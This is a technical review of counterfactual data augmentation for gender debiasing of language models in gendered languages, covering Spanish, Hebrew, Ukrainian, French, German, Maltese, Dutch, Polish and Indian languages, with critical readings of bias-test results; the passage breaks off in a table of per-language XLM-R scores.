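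The first step can be unreliable in Hebrew because the text usually omits vowel marks. The masculine and feminine forms of a verb therefore often look identical, and a parser has to infer the gender from context. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024) presents a newer Hebrew parser and warns that its predictions may reflect stereotypes in its training text. A debiasing method that relies on such a parser could start from a biased analysis.

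### How the model chooses the tags

Zmigrod and colleagues use a Markov random field for the third step. This is a model that gives every possible combination of tags a score by multiplying many small scores, each of which depends on one word or on two linked words. Combinations in which linked words agree get high scores. In symbols,

$$P(\mathbf{t})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\prod_{i}\phi_i(t_i)\,\prod_{i\to j}\psi_{ij}(t_i,t_j)$$

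Here $t_i$ is the tag of word $i$, $\mathbf{t}$ is the combination of all the tags, and $i\to j$ is a link in the dependency tree. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities of all combinations add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ scores how well two linked words agree. It depends only on their tags, their parts of speech and the type of link, so whatever the model learns about adjectives and nouns applies to every adjective and noun. Zmigrod and colleagues set these scores to make the tags of real sentences as probable as possible, using 14,187 sentences for Spanish and 5,241 for Hebrew.

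The factor $\phi$ discourages unnecessary changes:

$$\phi_i(t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } t \text{ is the word's original tag}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The strength parameter $\alpha$ is greater than 1, so a word keeps its original tag unless agreement favors a change strongly enough. With a very large $\alpha$, only the chosen noun would change. The researchers settled on a value of about 2.7.

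Suppose the noun is now *ingeniera* and the model has to choose a tag for *experto*. Let $\psi$ have invented values of 20 if the adjective and noun agree and 1 if they do not. Keeping the masculine tag scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and switching to feminine scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the adjective switches. If $\psi$ were 1.5 for agreement, the adjective would keep its old tag, because 2.7 is greater than 1.5.

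A real sentence has too many combinations of tags to score one by one. With just two possible tags per word, a sentence of 37 words, the average length in the researchers' tests, would have about 137 billion. Belief propagation finds the best combination without listing them all. It starts with the words at the ends of the tree's branches and records the best score each branch can reach for each possible tag of the next word toward the root. It repeats this up to the root, then goes back down to read off the best tag for each word. Because a tree has no cycles, the calculation can treat its branches separately and still find the exact best combination. The amount of computation grows in proportion to sentence length.

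To keep this exactness, Zmigrod and colleagues left out links between words that refer to the same person, such as *él* ("he") and a later *escritor* ("writer"), because such links could create cycles in the tree. Leaving them out causes some of the errors below.

### Accuracy on single sentences

To test the method, native speakers changed the gender of a noun in 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences and corrected the rest of each sentence by hand. The researchers compared the random field with a few fixed rules that made adjectives and articles agree with nouns in Spanish, and adjectives and verbs in Hebrew. In the table, precision is the share of the program's tag changes that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary tag changes it made. F1 combines the two. Form accuracy is the share of words with the right final spelling, excluding the noun the researchers changed themselves.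 All figures are percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Tag F1 | Tag accuracy | Form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, fixed rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, random field | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, fixed rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, random field | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 86.8 |

A version with a small neural network inside the random field did about equally well, with a tag F1 of 82.3 in Spanish and 73.1 in Hebrew.

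The accuracy figures make the method look better than it is. Together, the scores imply that only about one word in five needed a new tag, so a program that changed nothing would get about 80% of the tags right. Recall is more informative, and it shows that the method missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. If the misses were random, the method would fully correct a Spanish sentence with three agreeing words, like the one about the German engineer, only about 40% of the time. The real figure for such a simple sentence is probably higher, because many of the misses involve harder constructions.

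One sentence the method can get wrong is *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and writer"). When *ingeniero* becomes *ingeniera*, *escritor* may stay masculine. Two nouns joined by "and" don't normally have to share a gender, as in "a mother and son", so the agreement score between them is weak. Here *escritor* should change because both nouns describe the same person, but the random field lacks that information. In Spanish, the method also failed to change indirect objects and nouns that modify other nouns.

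### Effect on a language model

Zmigrod and colleagues then tested whether the repaired sentences reduce bias. They took a million Wikipedia sentences in each language and searched for nouns that refer to people, using a list they had taken from WordNet, a lexical database, and checked by hand. The list had 259 masculine–feminine pairs for Spanish and 95 for Hebrew. About 20% of the Spanish and Hebrew sentences contained a listed noun, compared with 10% in Italian and 7% in French. If a sentence mentioned several people, the program wrote a version for every combination of genders.

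For each language, they trained a small recurrent model (an older design than BERT) on the original text, on text augmented by plain swapping, and on text augmented with repaired sentences. They measured stereotyping by the log ratio of two probabilities,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{El ingeniero bueno}\ldots)}{P(\text{La ingeniera buena}\ldots)}$$

where each phrase ("the good engineer") is the start of a sentence. A ratio of 0 means that the model finds the two equally likely. They repeated this for other nouns and for the adjectives "bad", "smart" and "beautiful".

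Comparing whole phrases avoids a common fault in bias tests for languages with gender agreement, where grammar can be mistaken for a stereotype. After *Ella es* ("She is"), grammar alone makes *ingeniera* more likely than *ingeniero*, whatever the model associates with engineering. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids this in a Spanish test of newer models by leaving both the subject and the occupation blank, so that the model chooses between "he" with *ingeniero* and "she" with *ingeniera*. The log ratio may still overstate stereotyping, because Spanish uses the masculine for people of unknown gender and part of the preference for *El ingeniero* could come from that convention.

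On average, the repaired text reduced measured stereotyping by a factor of 2.5, ranging from 5.0 in Spanish to only 1.2 in Italian. Plain swapping reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages. According to the paper's abstract, the improvement came "without any sacrifice to grammaticality", but the results section makes an exception for Hebrew, where the random field was less accurate.

The log-likelihoods for one Spanish phrase show how plain swapping goes wrong. A value closer to zero means a more likely phrase.

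| Phrase | Original text | Plain swapping | Repaired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| La ingeniero buena (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

The grammaticality score is the average advantage of a correct phrase over the wrong phrase with the same article. When the model is trained on the original text, *El ingeniero bueno* has an advantage of 4.6 over *El ingeniera bueno*, and *La ingeniera buena* has an advantage of 1.9 over *La ingeniero buena*, so the score is 3.25. After plain swapping, the advantages are −0.7 and 1.2, and the score falls to 0.25. The model rates *El ingeniera bueno* as more likely than the correct masculine phrase, which makes sense because plain swapping filled its training text with *El ingeniera*. With repaired sentences,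 the advantages are 5.0 and 3.1, and the score rises to 4.05.

The stereotyping score is the difference in log-likelihood between the two correct phrases, which is 3.7 for the original text and 2.0 for the repaired text. If the logarithms are natural, the repaired text reduced the masculine phrase from about 40 times as likely as the feminine one to about 7 times. The paper prints a score of 6.2 for plain swapping, but the likelihoods it lists give 31.6 − 27.8 = 3.8. By that calculation, plain swapping left the bias in this phrase almost unchanged, whereas a score of 6.2 would mean that it made the bias much worse.

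Plain swapping did worst on the adjective "good". The paper's appendix lists likelihoods for the other three, from which readers can calculate the same difference. A negative difference means the feminine phrase is more likely.

| Adjective with "engineer" | Original text | Plain swapping | Repaired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.58 | −1.27 | −0.27 |
| Smart | 2.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Beautiful | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

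For "smart" and "beautiful", plain swapping reduced the difference slightly more than the repaired sentences did. For "bad" it overcorrected, although that result is doubtful because the masculine test phrase used *mal* instead of the correct *malo*. Plain swapping can therefore lower a stereotyping score in Spanish, but it also damages grammar, which measuring bias alone would not reveal. With all four adjectives, the model rated the phrase beginning *El ingeniera* as more likely than the one beginning *El ingeniero*.

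### Large language models as rewriters

Using the random field in a new language requires a treebank, a parser, a reinflection model and a list of nouns for people. Recent projects instead ask a large language model to rewrite the whole sentence. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025) did this for Ukrainian in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*. Ukrainian nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs show gender, so *Cherhovyi likar poinformuvav* ("the doctor on duty informed") becomes *Cherhova likarka poinformuvala* when the doctor is a woman.

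They took 1,513 sentences containing job titles, 83% of which were masculine and under 4% feminine. They gave each sentence to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions, a few examples and a list of the words to swap. The prompt also included three male and three female names, drawn at random from a frequency list, to keep the model from always choosing the same ones. This single request replaced the steps of inferring tags and reinflecting words.

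Sixteen native speakers reviewed GPT-4o-mini's Ukrainian output. They accepted 58.5% of the sentences unchanged, corrected 37.6% and discarded 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous. The model's errors included broken agreement, invented feminine job titles, unnecessary name changes and mishandled plurals. We can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4o-mini is better than the random field, because they count whole sentences while Zmigrod and colleagues counted words, and nobody ran the random field on the Ukrainian text.

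Nahurna and Romanyshyn used the corrected sentences to fine-tune Aya-101, an open multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. Ignoring names, fine-tuning raised the share of its rewrites that exactly matched the corrected version from 22% to 64%, compared with 62% for GPT-4o-mini. It got 82% of the job titles right, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison probably favoured GPT-4o-mini, because the corrected versions had started as its output. However, one in four of the female names that Aya-101 produced was Natalia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of overuse in English by pairing names of similar frequency.

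*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaces masculine plurals in French with collective nouns. For example, *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("Avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal*, with "readership" as the subject. This removes gender instead of swapping it, but the article, adjective and verb still have to change to match the new noun.

They compared each method's output with 500 sentences rewritten by hand, counting the share of words that differed. The unchanged sentences differed by 12.5%. A system of hand-written rules with a dictionary of 315 collective nouns reduced this to about 4%. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 12.3% when it had to find the collective nouns itself, hardly better than no rewriting, and 4.5% when the prompt supplied them. The model handled grammatical agreement well but often chose an unsuitable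 noun or invented one. Asking it to correct the rules' output raised the difference to 10.1%, partly because it sometimes restored the masculine plurals.

Language models can also help decide which nouns to swap. The Spanish word *alemán* can mean a German man or the German language, and Zmigrod and colleagues had no way to tell the two apart. A program that treats every *alemán* as a person would turn *Habla alemán* ("She speaks German") into nonsense. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI models to label every noun and pronoun in a Spanish sentence by its grammatical gender and by whether it refers to a person. Four Spanish datasets contained between four and six masculine words for people for every feminine one. Part of this imbalance arises because the researchers deliberately counted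 masculine plurals for mixed groups as male.

Word lists are still used where they work, partly because they are cheaper than calling a language model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a method for English that swaps gendered words in every response a model produces during training. The method uses a fixed word list because calling a language model for each response would be expensive and might introduce other demographic changes.

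Better rewriting alone does not prove that the counterfactuals reduce bias. Nahurna and Romanyshyn tested theirs on a different task, training a program to recognise job titles in text. The program found 80% of feminine titles, up from 69%, but the share of masculine titles it found fell from 64% to 59%. This shows that counterfactuals can help with under-represented words, but gives little evidence about whether they reduce stereotypes.

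*GBEM-UA* (Buleshnyi, Buleshnyi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring bias, using Ukrainian hiring questions that varied the candidate's gender, profession and experience. It compared a projection method with fine-tuning on gender-balanced examples, using three small generative models for the fine-tuning. The table shows the gap between a model's results for male and female candidates when the question used feminine job titles. A gap of 0 is ideal.

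| Model | Untouched | Projection method | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.246 | 0.237 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.079 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the gap in two models and created one in the third. Accuracy on the hiring questions also rose to about 0.9, so some of the reduction may come from learning the task. The more often a model correctly judges candidates by their experience, the less it can treat men and women differently.

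GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus are well behind current models, so agreement between ordinary masculine and feminine forms is probably a smaller obstacle now. *GRUFF* (2026) found that language models match German pronouns to masculine and feminine nouns almost perfectly, but almost never produce *xier* and *en*, newer pronouns that some non-binary people use, unless the prompt includes an example. Counterfactuals that go beyond swapping men and women therefore remain difficult.

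Polish models had similar trouble with gender-inclusive wording. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) asked models to replace masculine forms that stand for everyone with wording that names women as well as men. Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, had an F1 of 0.4 out of 100, which rose only to 1.8 with a few examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on more than 23,000 human-written examples, it reached 59.9.

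## German and Maltese: reusing the English procedure with a translated word list

Many languages lack the treebanks and inflection tools that Zmigrod and colleagues used to repair grammar after a swap. An easier option is to keep the English procedure and translate only the bias test sentences and the word list used to produce the counterfactuals. Researchers have tried this in German, where the attempt failed at the stage of measuring bias, and in Maltese, where they went on to produce a debiased model.

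### German: a test that measured grammar

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, measured gender bias in English and German versions of BERT but reported fine-tuning results only for the English one. They fine-tuned it on GAP, a set of 4,454 Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, after applying CDS to swap names as well as gendered words.

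To measure bias, they chose 60 occupations from US labour statistics. Women held at least 88% of the jobs in 20 of these, at most 3.3% in another 20, and about half in the rest. The researchers combined each occupation with 18 words for people, such as "he" and "my mother", in five templates such as "___ works as a ___". This gave 5,400 sentences in each language. For each sentence, they calculated how much the occupation changes the probability of the word for the person:

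$$\text{association}=\log\frac{P(\text{person word}\mid\text{occupation visible})}{P(\text{person word}\mid\text{occupation hidden})}$$

Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.4 when both blanks are empty and 0.2 when the occupation blank is filled with "kindergarten teacher". The association is log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. A positive value means the occupation makes the word more likely.

The table shows the average association for female words minus the average for male words, calculated from the published averages. A value of 0 means the occupations affect both equally.

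| Occupations | English BERT, untouched | English BERT, after CDS | German BERT, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Evenly split | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Mostly men | −0.99 | −0.08 | 0.68 |

Before fine-tuning, the English model followed the labour statistics, except that it also leaned male for the evenly split occupations. Fine-tuning greatly reduced all three gaps. However, Bartl and colleagues did not fine-tune a second model on unaltered GAP text, which already mentions men and women equally often, so some of the improvement may come from GAP itself rather than the swaps.

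The German gaps are almost the same for all three groups, so the test does not distinguish nursing from roofing. The cause is grammatical gender, which can be mistaken for a stereotype in German, as in Spanish. "___ works as a plumber" could describe anyone, but the ending *-in* in *___ arbeitet als Klempnerin* makes *sie* ("she") much more likely, and *Klempner* does the same for *er* ("he"). German associations were therefore high in all three groups, at about 2.1 for female words and 1.4 for male ones. A value of 2.1 means the word became about eight times as likely. Bartl and colleagues suggest that female words scored higher because the feminine form has an extra ending, while the masculine form is the default.

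German BERT could still have stereotypes that these scores miss, because the effect of grammar could easily hide them. The scores also provide no evidence about whether CDS works in German. In *The association of gender bias with BERT* (2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, Bartl explains that the German debiasing experiments were dropped because there was no usable way to measure bias. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, describe the method as "less successful in German", but it was the bias test that failed.

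### Making the Maltese counterfactuals

Maltese is a Semitic language with much Romance vocabulary, and it marks gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs. "He works" is *hu jaħdem* and "she works" is *hi taħdem*. Swapping only the pronoun in *hu jaħdem* gives the ungrammatical *hi jaħdem*.

Galea and Borg tested two masked language models, BERTu and mBERTu. BERTu was trained only on Maltese text, while mBERTu is mBERT with further training on Maltese.

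1. They machine-translated an English list of gendered word pairs from Zhao and colleagues, and a native-speaking linguist corrected it. They dropped pairs with no Maltese equivalent and pairs that became duplicates, such as those for "gal" and "chick", which are both *tfajla*. This left 193 pairs.
2. They collected 411,000 sentences that neither model had seen.
3. A script swapped every listed word and left the rest of the sentence alone. This altered 17.4% of the sentences.
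4. They fine-tuned both models on the originals and the swapped copies together, which is two-sided CDA.

In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors, so the rate among all swapped sentences is probably between about 20% and 32%. If 17.4% of the 411,000 sentences produced a swapped copy, roughly 18,000 of the 71,500 or so copies contained errors. Galea and Borg considered this too many to correct by hand.

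An error rate of one in four is lower than one might expect for a language whose verbs agree in gender. One likely reason is that Maltese plural verbs have the same form for men and women, so "women" can be changed to "men" without changing the verb. Reviewers corrected or discarded a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's Ukrainian sentences, 41%, but they were looking for more than grammatical errors, and every Ukrainian sentence contained a job title.

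### What happened to the scores

For comparison, Galea and Borg also fine-tuned BERT and mBERT on English Wikipedia sentences, 18.3% of which they altered using the original English word list. The table gives each model's CrowS-Pairs score (ideally 50) and average SEAT effect size (ideally 0).

| Model | Training text | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | SEAT before | SEAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
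| BERTu | Maltese | 55.40 | 49.19 | 0.530 | 0.460 |
| mBERTu | Maltese | 51.20 | 48.83 | 0.540 | 0.462 |
| BERT | English | 60.50 | 55.60 | 0.620 | 0.752 |
| mBERT | English | 52.53 | 50.72 | 1.030 | 0.563 |

Galea and Borg treat every lower CrowS-Pairs score as an improvement. This is right for BERTu, which went from 5.40 points above the neutral score of 50 to 0.81 below it. But mBERTu went from 1.20 points above neutral to 1.17 below, so it ended up about as far from neutral as it started. On the Maltese test's 1,677 pairs, choosing at random would give a score between about 47.6 and 52.4 in 95% of trials. Both mBERTu scores are within that range, so there was little measurable bias to correct.

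The text also reports that SEAT scores fell for the English and Maltese models, but English BERT's score rose from 0.620 to 0.752. This is unlikely to be a misprint, because Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) also applied CDA to English BERT in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, and its SEAT average rose from 0.620 to 0.722. They doubt that SEAT is reliable, partly because it found no significant gender bias in GPT-2. In their BERT experiment, CDA lowered the results of two of the six SEAT tests, left one almost unchanged and raised another by 0.4. The Maltese averages fell by only 0.07 and 0.08, which is small compared with changes of that size.

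In the mBERT row, Galea and Borg present 52.53 as the "before" score on the English pairs, but *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* (Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, 2024) reports the same figure for mBERT on the Maltese pairs. If the "before" score comes from Maltese and the "after" score from English, the two are not comparable.

### The score covers more than gender

Fort and colleagues created the Maltese version of CrowS-Pairs by having native speakers translate the sentences and adapt names, foods and places. It covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. Their score for BERTu over all nine was 55.4, the same as Galea and Borg's starting score. English BERT's 60.50 also matches its score over all nine kinds in the original test by Nangia and colleagues, where it scored 58.0 on the gender pairs. Galea and Borg therefore appear to have judged a gender correction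 mainly on pairs that test for other kinds of bias.

This makes BERTu's improvement harder to interpret. A fall of 6.21 points means the model chose the stereotyped sentence in about 104 fewer pairs. If gender pairs are as common in the Maltese set as in the English original, there are only about 290 of them. If they alone accounted for the fall, the gender score would have dropped by about 36 points, a severe overcorrection. More plausibly, much of the change occurred in pairs about other groups.

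Such changes can happen without any swaps aimed at those groups. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to debias models for gender and race, and found that scores for nationality, religion and other categories changed too. A separate score for the Maltese gender pairs would show how much of BERTu's improvement concerned gender.

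Gender agreement also makes it harder to write pairs that differ only in the words naming the group. When Fort and colleagues reviewed pairs with other differences, grammar prevented them from fixing 75 of 252 in French but only 1 of 275 in English.

### Comparison with other methods

Galea and Borg also tested three other debiasing methods on the Maltese models.

- **Dropout** randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The researchers raised the dropout rate and trained the models further on the same text without swaps. The idea is that interrupting the model in this way keeps it from relying on stereotyped associations.
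- **GuiDebias** fine-tunes a model on short sentences designed to reduce gender bias while preserving its general ability. Galea and Borg made one Maltese version by machine translation. For another, they had ChatGPT write new sentences from the corrected word list, then checked them by hand.
- **Auto-Debias**, which Guo, Yang and Abbasi introduced in *Auto-Debias* (2022), finds prompts that bring out a model's bias and trains it to respond more similarly for men and women.

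| Method | BERTu CrowS-Pairs | BERTu SEAT | mBERTu CrowS-Pairs | mBERTu SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55.40 | 0.530 | 51.20 | 0.540 |
| CDA | 49.19 | 0.460 | 48.83 | 0.462 |
| Dropout | 53.92 | 0.737 | 50.16 | 0.345 |
| GuiDebias, checked sentences | 55.46 | 0.529 | 53.31 | 0.281 |
| GuiDebias, machine-translated | 57.84 | 0.530 | 51.58 | 0.430 |
| Auto-Debias | 52.78 | 0.495 | 54.56 | 0.341 |

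Galea and Borg conclude that CDA was the most effective method for Maltese, and it did give BERTu its best result on both tests. On mBERTu, however, every other method lowered the SEAT score more than CDA did, and dropout came closer to 50 on the other test. Galea and Borg also conclude that GuiDebias increased bias in both models, yet it produced the lowest SEAT score in the table, 0.281 for mBERTu. The two tests often disagree, so the ranking of the methods depends largely on which test the reader trusts.

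The English results don't clearly rank the methods either. In the scores that Lan and colleagues list for English BERT on the gender pairs alone, CDA lowered the score from 58.01 to 56.11, dropout lowered it to 55.34, and Auto-Debias lowered it to 54.92. There are 262 pairs, so the difference between CDA and Auto-Debias is only three pairs.

Because the dropout models trained on the same sentences without swaps, their results roughly indicate how much further training achieves by itself. BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score fell by 1.5 points with dropout and by 6.2 with CDA, so the swaps probably contributed. The comparison is imperfect because the dropout rate also changed.

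Nastas's bachelor's thesis, *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution* (2025), compared two copies of BERTje, a Dutch model. Nastas trained one on 619 stories told by children and the other on the same stories after CDS. The test used 100 sentences with a blank for a male or female word, such as "prince" or "princess". The copy trained on unaltered stories was less biased than the original model in 62 sentences, and the copy trained on swapped stories was less biased than the original in 56. The swapped-story copy was less biased than the unaltered-story copy in only 45.

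The swaps therefore added no measurable benefit. Nastas suggests that the children's stories may already have contained many unconventional characters, and that the swaps made these characters conventional. The Dutch swaps also caused grammatical errors, such as changing *de jongen* ("the boy") to *de meisje* instead of *het meisje* ("the girl").

### Grammar in the Maltese word vectors

Galea and Borg also plotted the models' word vectors in two dimensions. In BERTu before CDA, *tabib* ("male doctor") was near the word for "competent" and *tabiba* ("female doctor") was near "incompetent". After CDA, the two words for "doctor" were still far apart, which Galea and Borg take as a sign of remaining bias. But masculine and feminine nouns occur with different verb and adjective forms, so their vectors should differ somewhat even in an unbiased model.

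Another map showed *ikrah* ("ugly") and *kattiv* ("cruel") close to the word for a male teacher, which the researchers attribute to a negative stereotype of male teachers. But both adjectives are masculine (the feminine forms are *kerha* and *kattiva*), so grammatical agreement alone could explain why they are closer to a masculine noun. The same confusion of grammar with bias made the German test unreliable. The words for "competent" and "incompetent" have one form for both genders, so the contrast between the two doctors is better evidence of a stereotype.

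### Whether a noisy swap is worth using

Faulty sentences made up only about 4% of the Maltese training text, because most sentences contained no listed word and most swaps were grammatical. So few errors might do little harm, but Galea and Borg did not test whether the models had become worse at Maltese. CrowS-Pairs cannot detect such damage, because a model that could no longer process Maltese and chose between sentences at random would score about 50, which counts as ideal. Meade and colleagues found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which makes it hard to tell whether debiasing has worked.

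Plain swapping damaged a model's grammar in the Spanish experiment by Zmigrod and colleagues, and the same kind of test would be easy to run in Maltese. Researchers could compare the probabilities BERTu assigns to *hi taħdem* and the incorrect *hi jaħdem* before and after CDA. If the correct form lost much of its advantage, CDA would have improved BERTu's bias score while damaging its grammar.

A noisy swap may also no longer be the only practical choice for Maltese. Galea and Borg judged the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for GuiDebias to be of high quality, but they did not use ChatGPT to repair the swapped sentences. A language model could have checked far more of those sentences than a person could.

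## Six Indian languages: English data, translated data and pooled data compared

Galea and Borg swapped words in Maltese sentences, and about a quarter of the swapped copies were ungrammatical. An alternative is to swap the words in English and then machine-translate the sentence, so that the translation system supplies matching articles, adjectives and verbs. Vashishtha and colleagues made counterfactuals this way for Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. They compared training on these translations with training on English counterfactuals alone, and with training on all six languages at once.

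Experiments of this kind are rare. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 74 included no test of a debiasing method. Vashishtha and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to debias multilingual models in several languages and measure how far debiasing in one language reduces bias in another. Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, have since tested debiasing methods on Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, Thai and English.

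### A DisCo test with Indian names

The test is a multilingual version of DisCo, which checks whether a model fills a blank differently for men's and women's names. Vashishtha and colleagues started from Webster and colleagues' 14 English templates. Five are about study, as in "PERSON's best subject at school was ___", and six are about likes and interests. None mentions an occupation, and four are variants of "PERSON likes to ___", so the test covers a narrower range of topics than one might expect from 14 templates.

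The researchers made two versions of each template, one with a male name and one with a female name, and translated both with Microsoft's Bing translator to get both forms of verbs that mark gender. Native speakers then corrected the grammar, checked the meaning, and made the two versions as alike as possible apart from the gendered forms. They were all colleagues of the researchers and men in their mid-twenties. The lack of women probably matters less here than it would for a test like CrowS-Pairs, because these annotators were checking translations rather than choosing stereotypes.

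The researchers collected surnames typical of each language community from Wikipedia. They used these to sort open lists of Indian names by language, then converted each name to that language's script. The number of male–female name pairs varies widely.

| Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi | Marathi | Bengali | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 33 | 19 |

These numbers affect the scores because DisCo's chi-squared test detects small differences between the genders more easily with more names. Suppose a model gives a certain answer for about 60% of the male names and 40% of the female ones. In Hindi, that is 98 of 164 male names and 66 of 164 female names, which gives a chi-squared value of 12.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. In Tamil, it is 11 of 19 male names and 8 of 19 female names, which gives only 0.9. The same tendency would therefore count as bias in Hindi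 but not in Tamil. Averages over the six languages also give Tamil's 19 pairs the same weight as Hindi's 164.

A score of 1 means that all the answers are gendered, and the untreated models score as high as 0.94. The male and female prompts can differ in their verbs, which may raise the scores in some languages. But Bengali verbs do not change with gender, and Bengali has the highest or joint-highest score in all three untreated models. The names may explain more, because Indian names often indicate religion, caste and region as well as gender. If the male names on a list come from a different mix of communities than the female names, some of the difference in the answers is unrelated to gender. Webster and colleagues checked their English names by sorting them into random groups, which gave scores near zero. Vashishtha and colleagues report no such check for the Indian names.

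A low score can also be misleading, because a model that gave the same three answers for every name would score a perfect 0 even if the answers made no sense. Vashishtha and colleagues do not report how well the models handled language after training, so damage to a model could look like reduced bias.

Delobelle and colleagues recommend DisCo as one of the better scores for a model's associations, because it doesn't depend on a choice of internal vectors. They found no tangible evidence that several other bias scores were related to the results of tests on real tasks, but they did not compare DisCo with those tests.

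### Making the counterfactuals

The researchers prepared the training data in four steps.

1. They took keywords for Indian foods, places, languages and religions from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and selected 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing them.
2. They added pairs of Indian names to a list of 193 gendered English word pairs.
3. They swapped the listed words and names in the English sentences.
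4. They machine-translated the results into the six languages.

The researchers chose sentences about India because a small general sample of Wikipedia might contain very few of them. They kept the sample small partly to save energy, since debiasing a model for each language on the whole corpus would take far more computation.

A program paired male and female names by spelling, looking for the smallest edit distance, which is the number of letters one must insert, delete or change to turn one name into the other. "Anil" and "Anita", for example, are two edits apart. This method can pair a very common name with a rare one. Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoided that problem in English by matching names on frequency.

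Translation handles most of the grammar, though it can add errors or lose the gender that the swap was meant to change. All six languages also receive translations of the same 20,000 sentences, so adding Marathi to Hindi gives the model more text but no new content, and none of the text comes from Hindi or Marathi writers.

This limits which stereotypes the data can correct. Gamboa and colleagues describe a project that held workshops with women in rural India to collect examples of gender bias in Hindi. It found that Hindi-speaking communities associated men with curiosity and women with reserve. English Wikipedia articles about Indian food and religion may contain few sentences expressing these stereotypes, so swapping the gendered words in those articles may do little to weaken them.

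### The five training setups

Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned three masked language models: XLM-R (270 million parameters, 100 languages), mBERT (110 million parameters, 104 languages) and IndicBERT (12 million parameters, 12 languages used in India).

The table lists the five training setups. In the two target-language setups, a separate model is trained for each of the six languages. Each step processes 32 sentences. The paper gives the 50,000 steps for English, and the other step counts are calculated from a single pass over 20,000 sentences per language.

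| Setup | Training text | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| English only | English counterfactuals | 50,000 |
| Target only | The language being tested | 625 |
| Target plus English | The language being tested and English | 1,250 or more |
| Six pooled | All six Indian languages | 3,750 |
| Six plus English | All six Indian languages and English | 4,375 or more |

If the 20,000 sentences do not include the swapped copies, the calculated figures double. Even then, English-only training was 40 times as long as target-only training.

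It is also unclear which English sentences the English-only models trained on. The paper first describes swapping words in English Wikipedia generally, and introduces the 20,000 sentences about India when it turns to the other languages. The English-only models trained for 50,000 steps, or 1.6 million sentences, which would mean going through a set of 20,000 eighty times. The researchers say they made a single pass in the other setups because data in those languages was limited, which suggests that the English set was larger. The English-only models therefore probably trained on general Wikipedia text, perhaps without any swapped Indian names.

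### Average scores

The table shows the average DisCo score over the six Indian languages. Lower is better.

| Setup | XLM-R | mBERT | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Target only | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Target plus English | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Six pooled | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Six plus English | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Training on English data alone helped a little in XLM-R but not in mBERT or IndicBERT. Training on the target language alone did about as well in XLM-R and slightly better in the other two. Combining the target language with English beat either one alone in all three models, although the gain over target-only training was just 0.02 in mBERT and IndicBERT.

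Vashishtha and colleagues emphasize the pool of six languages more, calling its performance dominant. That description fits IndicBERT, where pooling reduced the average by 0.10 and no other setup reduced it by more than about 0.03. In XLM-R, the pool was only 0.01 ahead of target plus English. They describe the mBERT results as similar, but there the pool was 0.02 behind target plus English and only 0.01 better than no treatment.

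### Results by language

The scores for XLM-R show how uneven the effects were. For English itself, "English only" and "target only" are the same setup.

| Setup | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Bengali | Tamil | Gujarati | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
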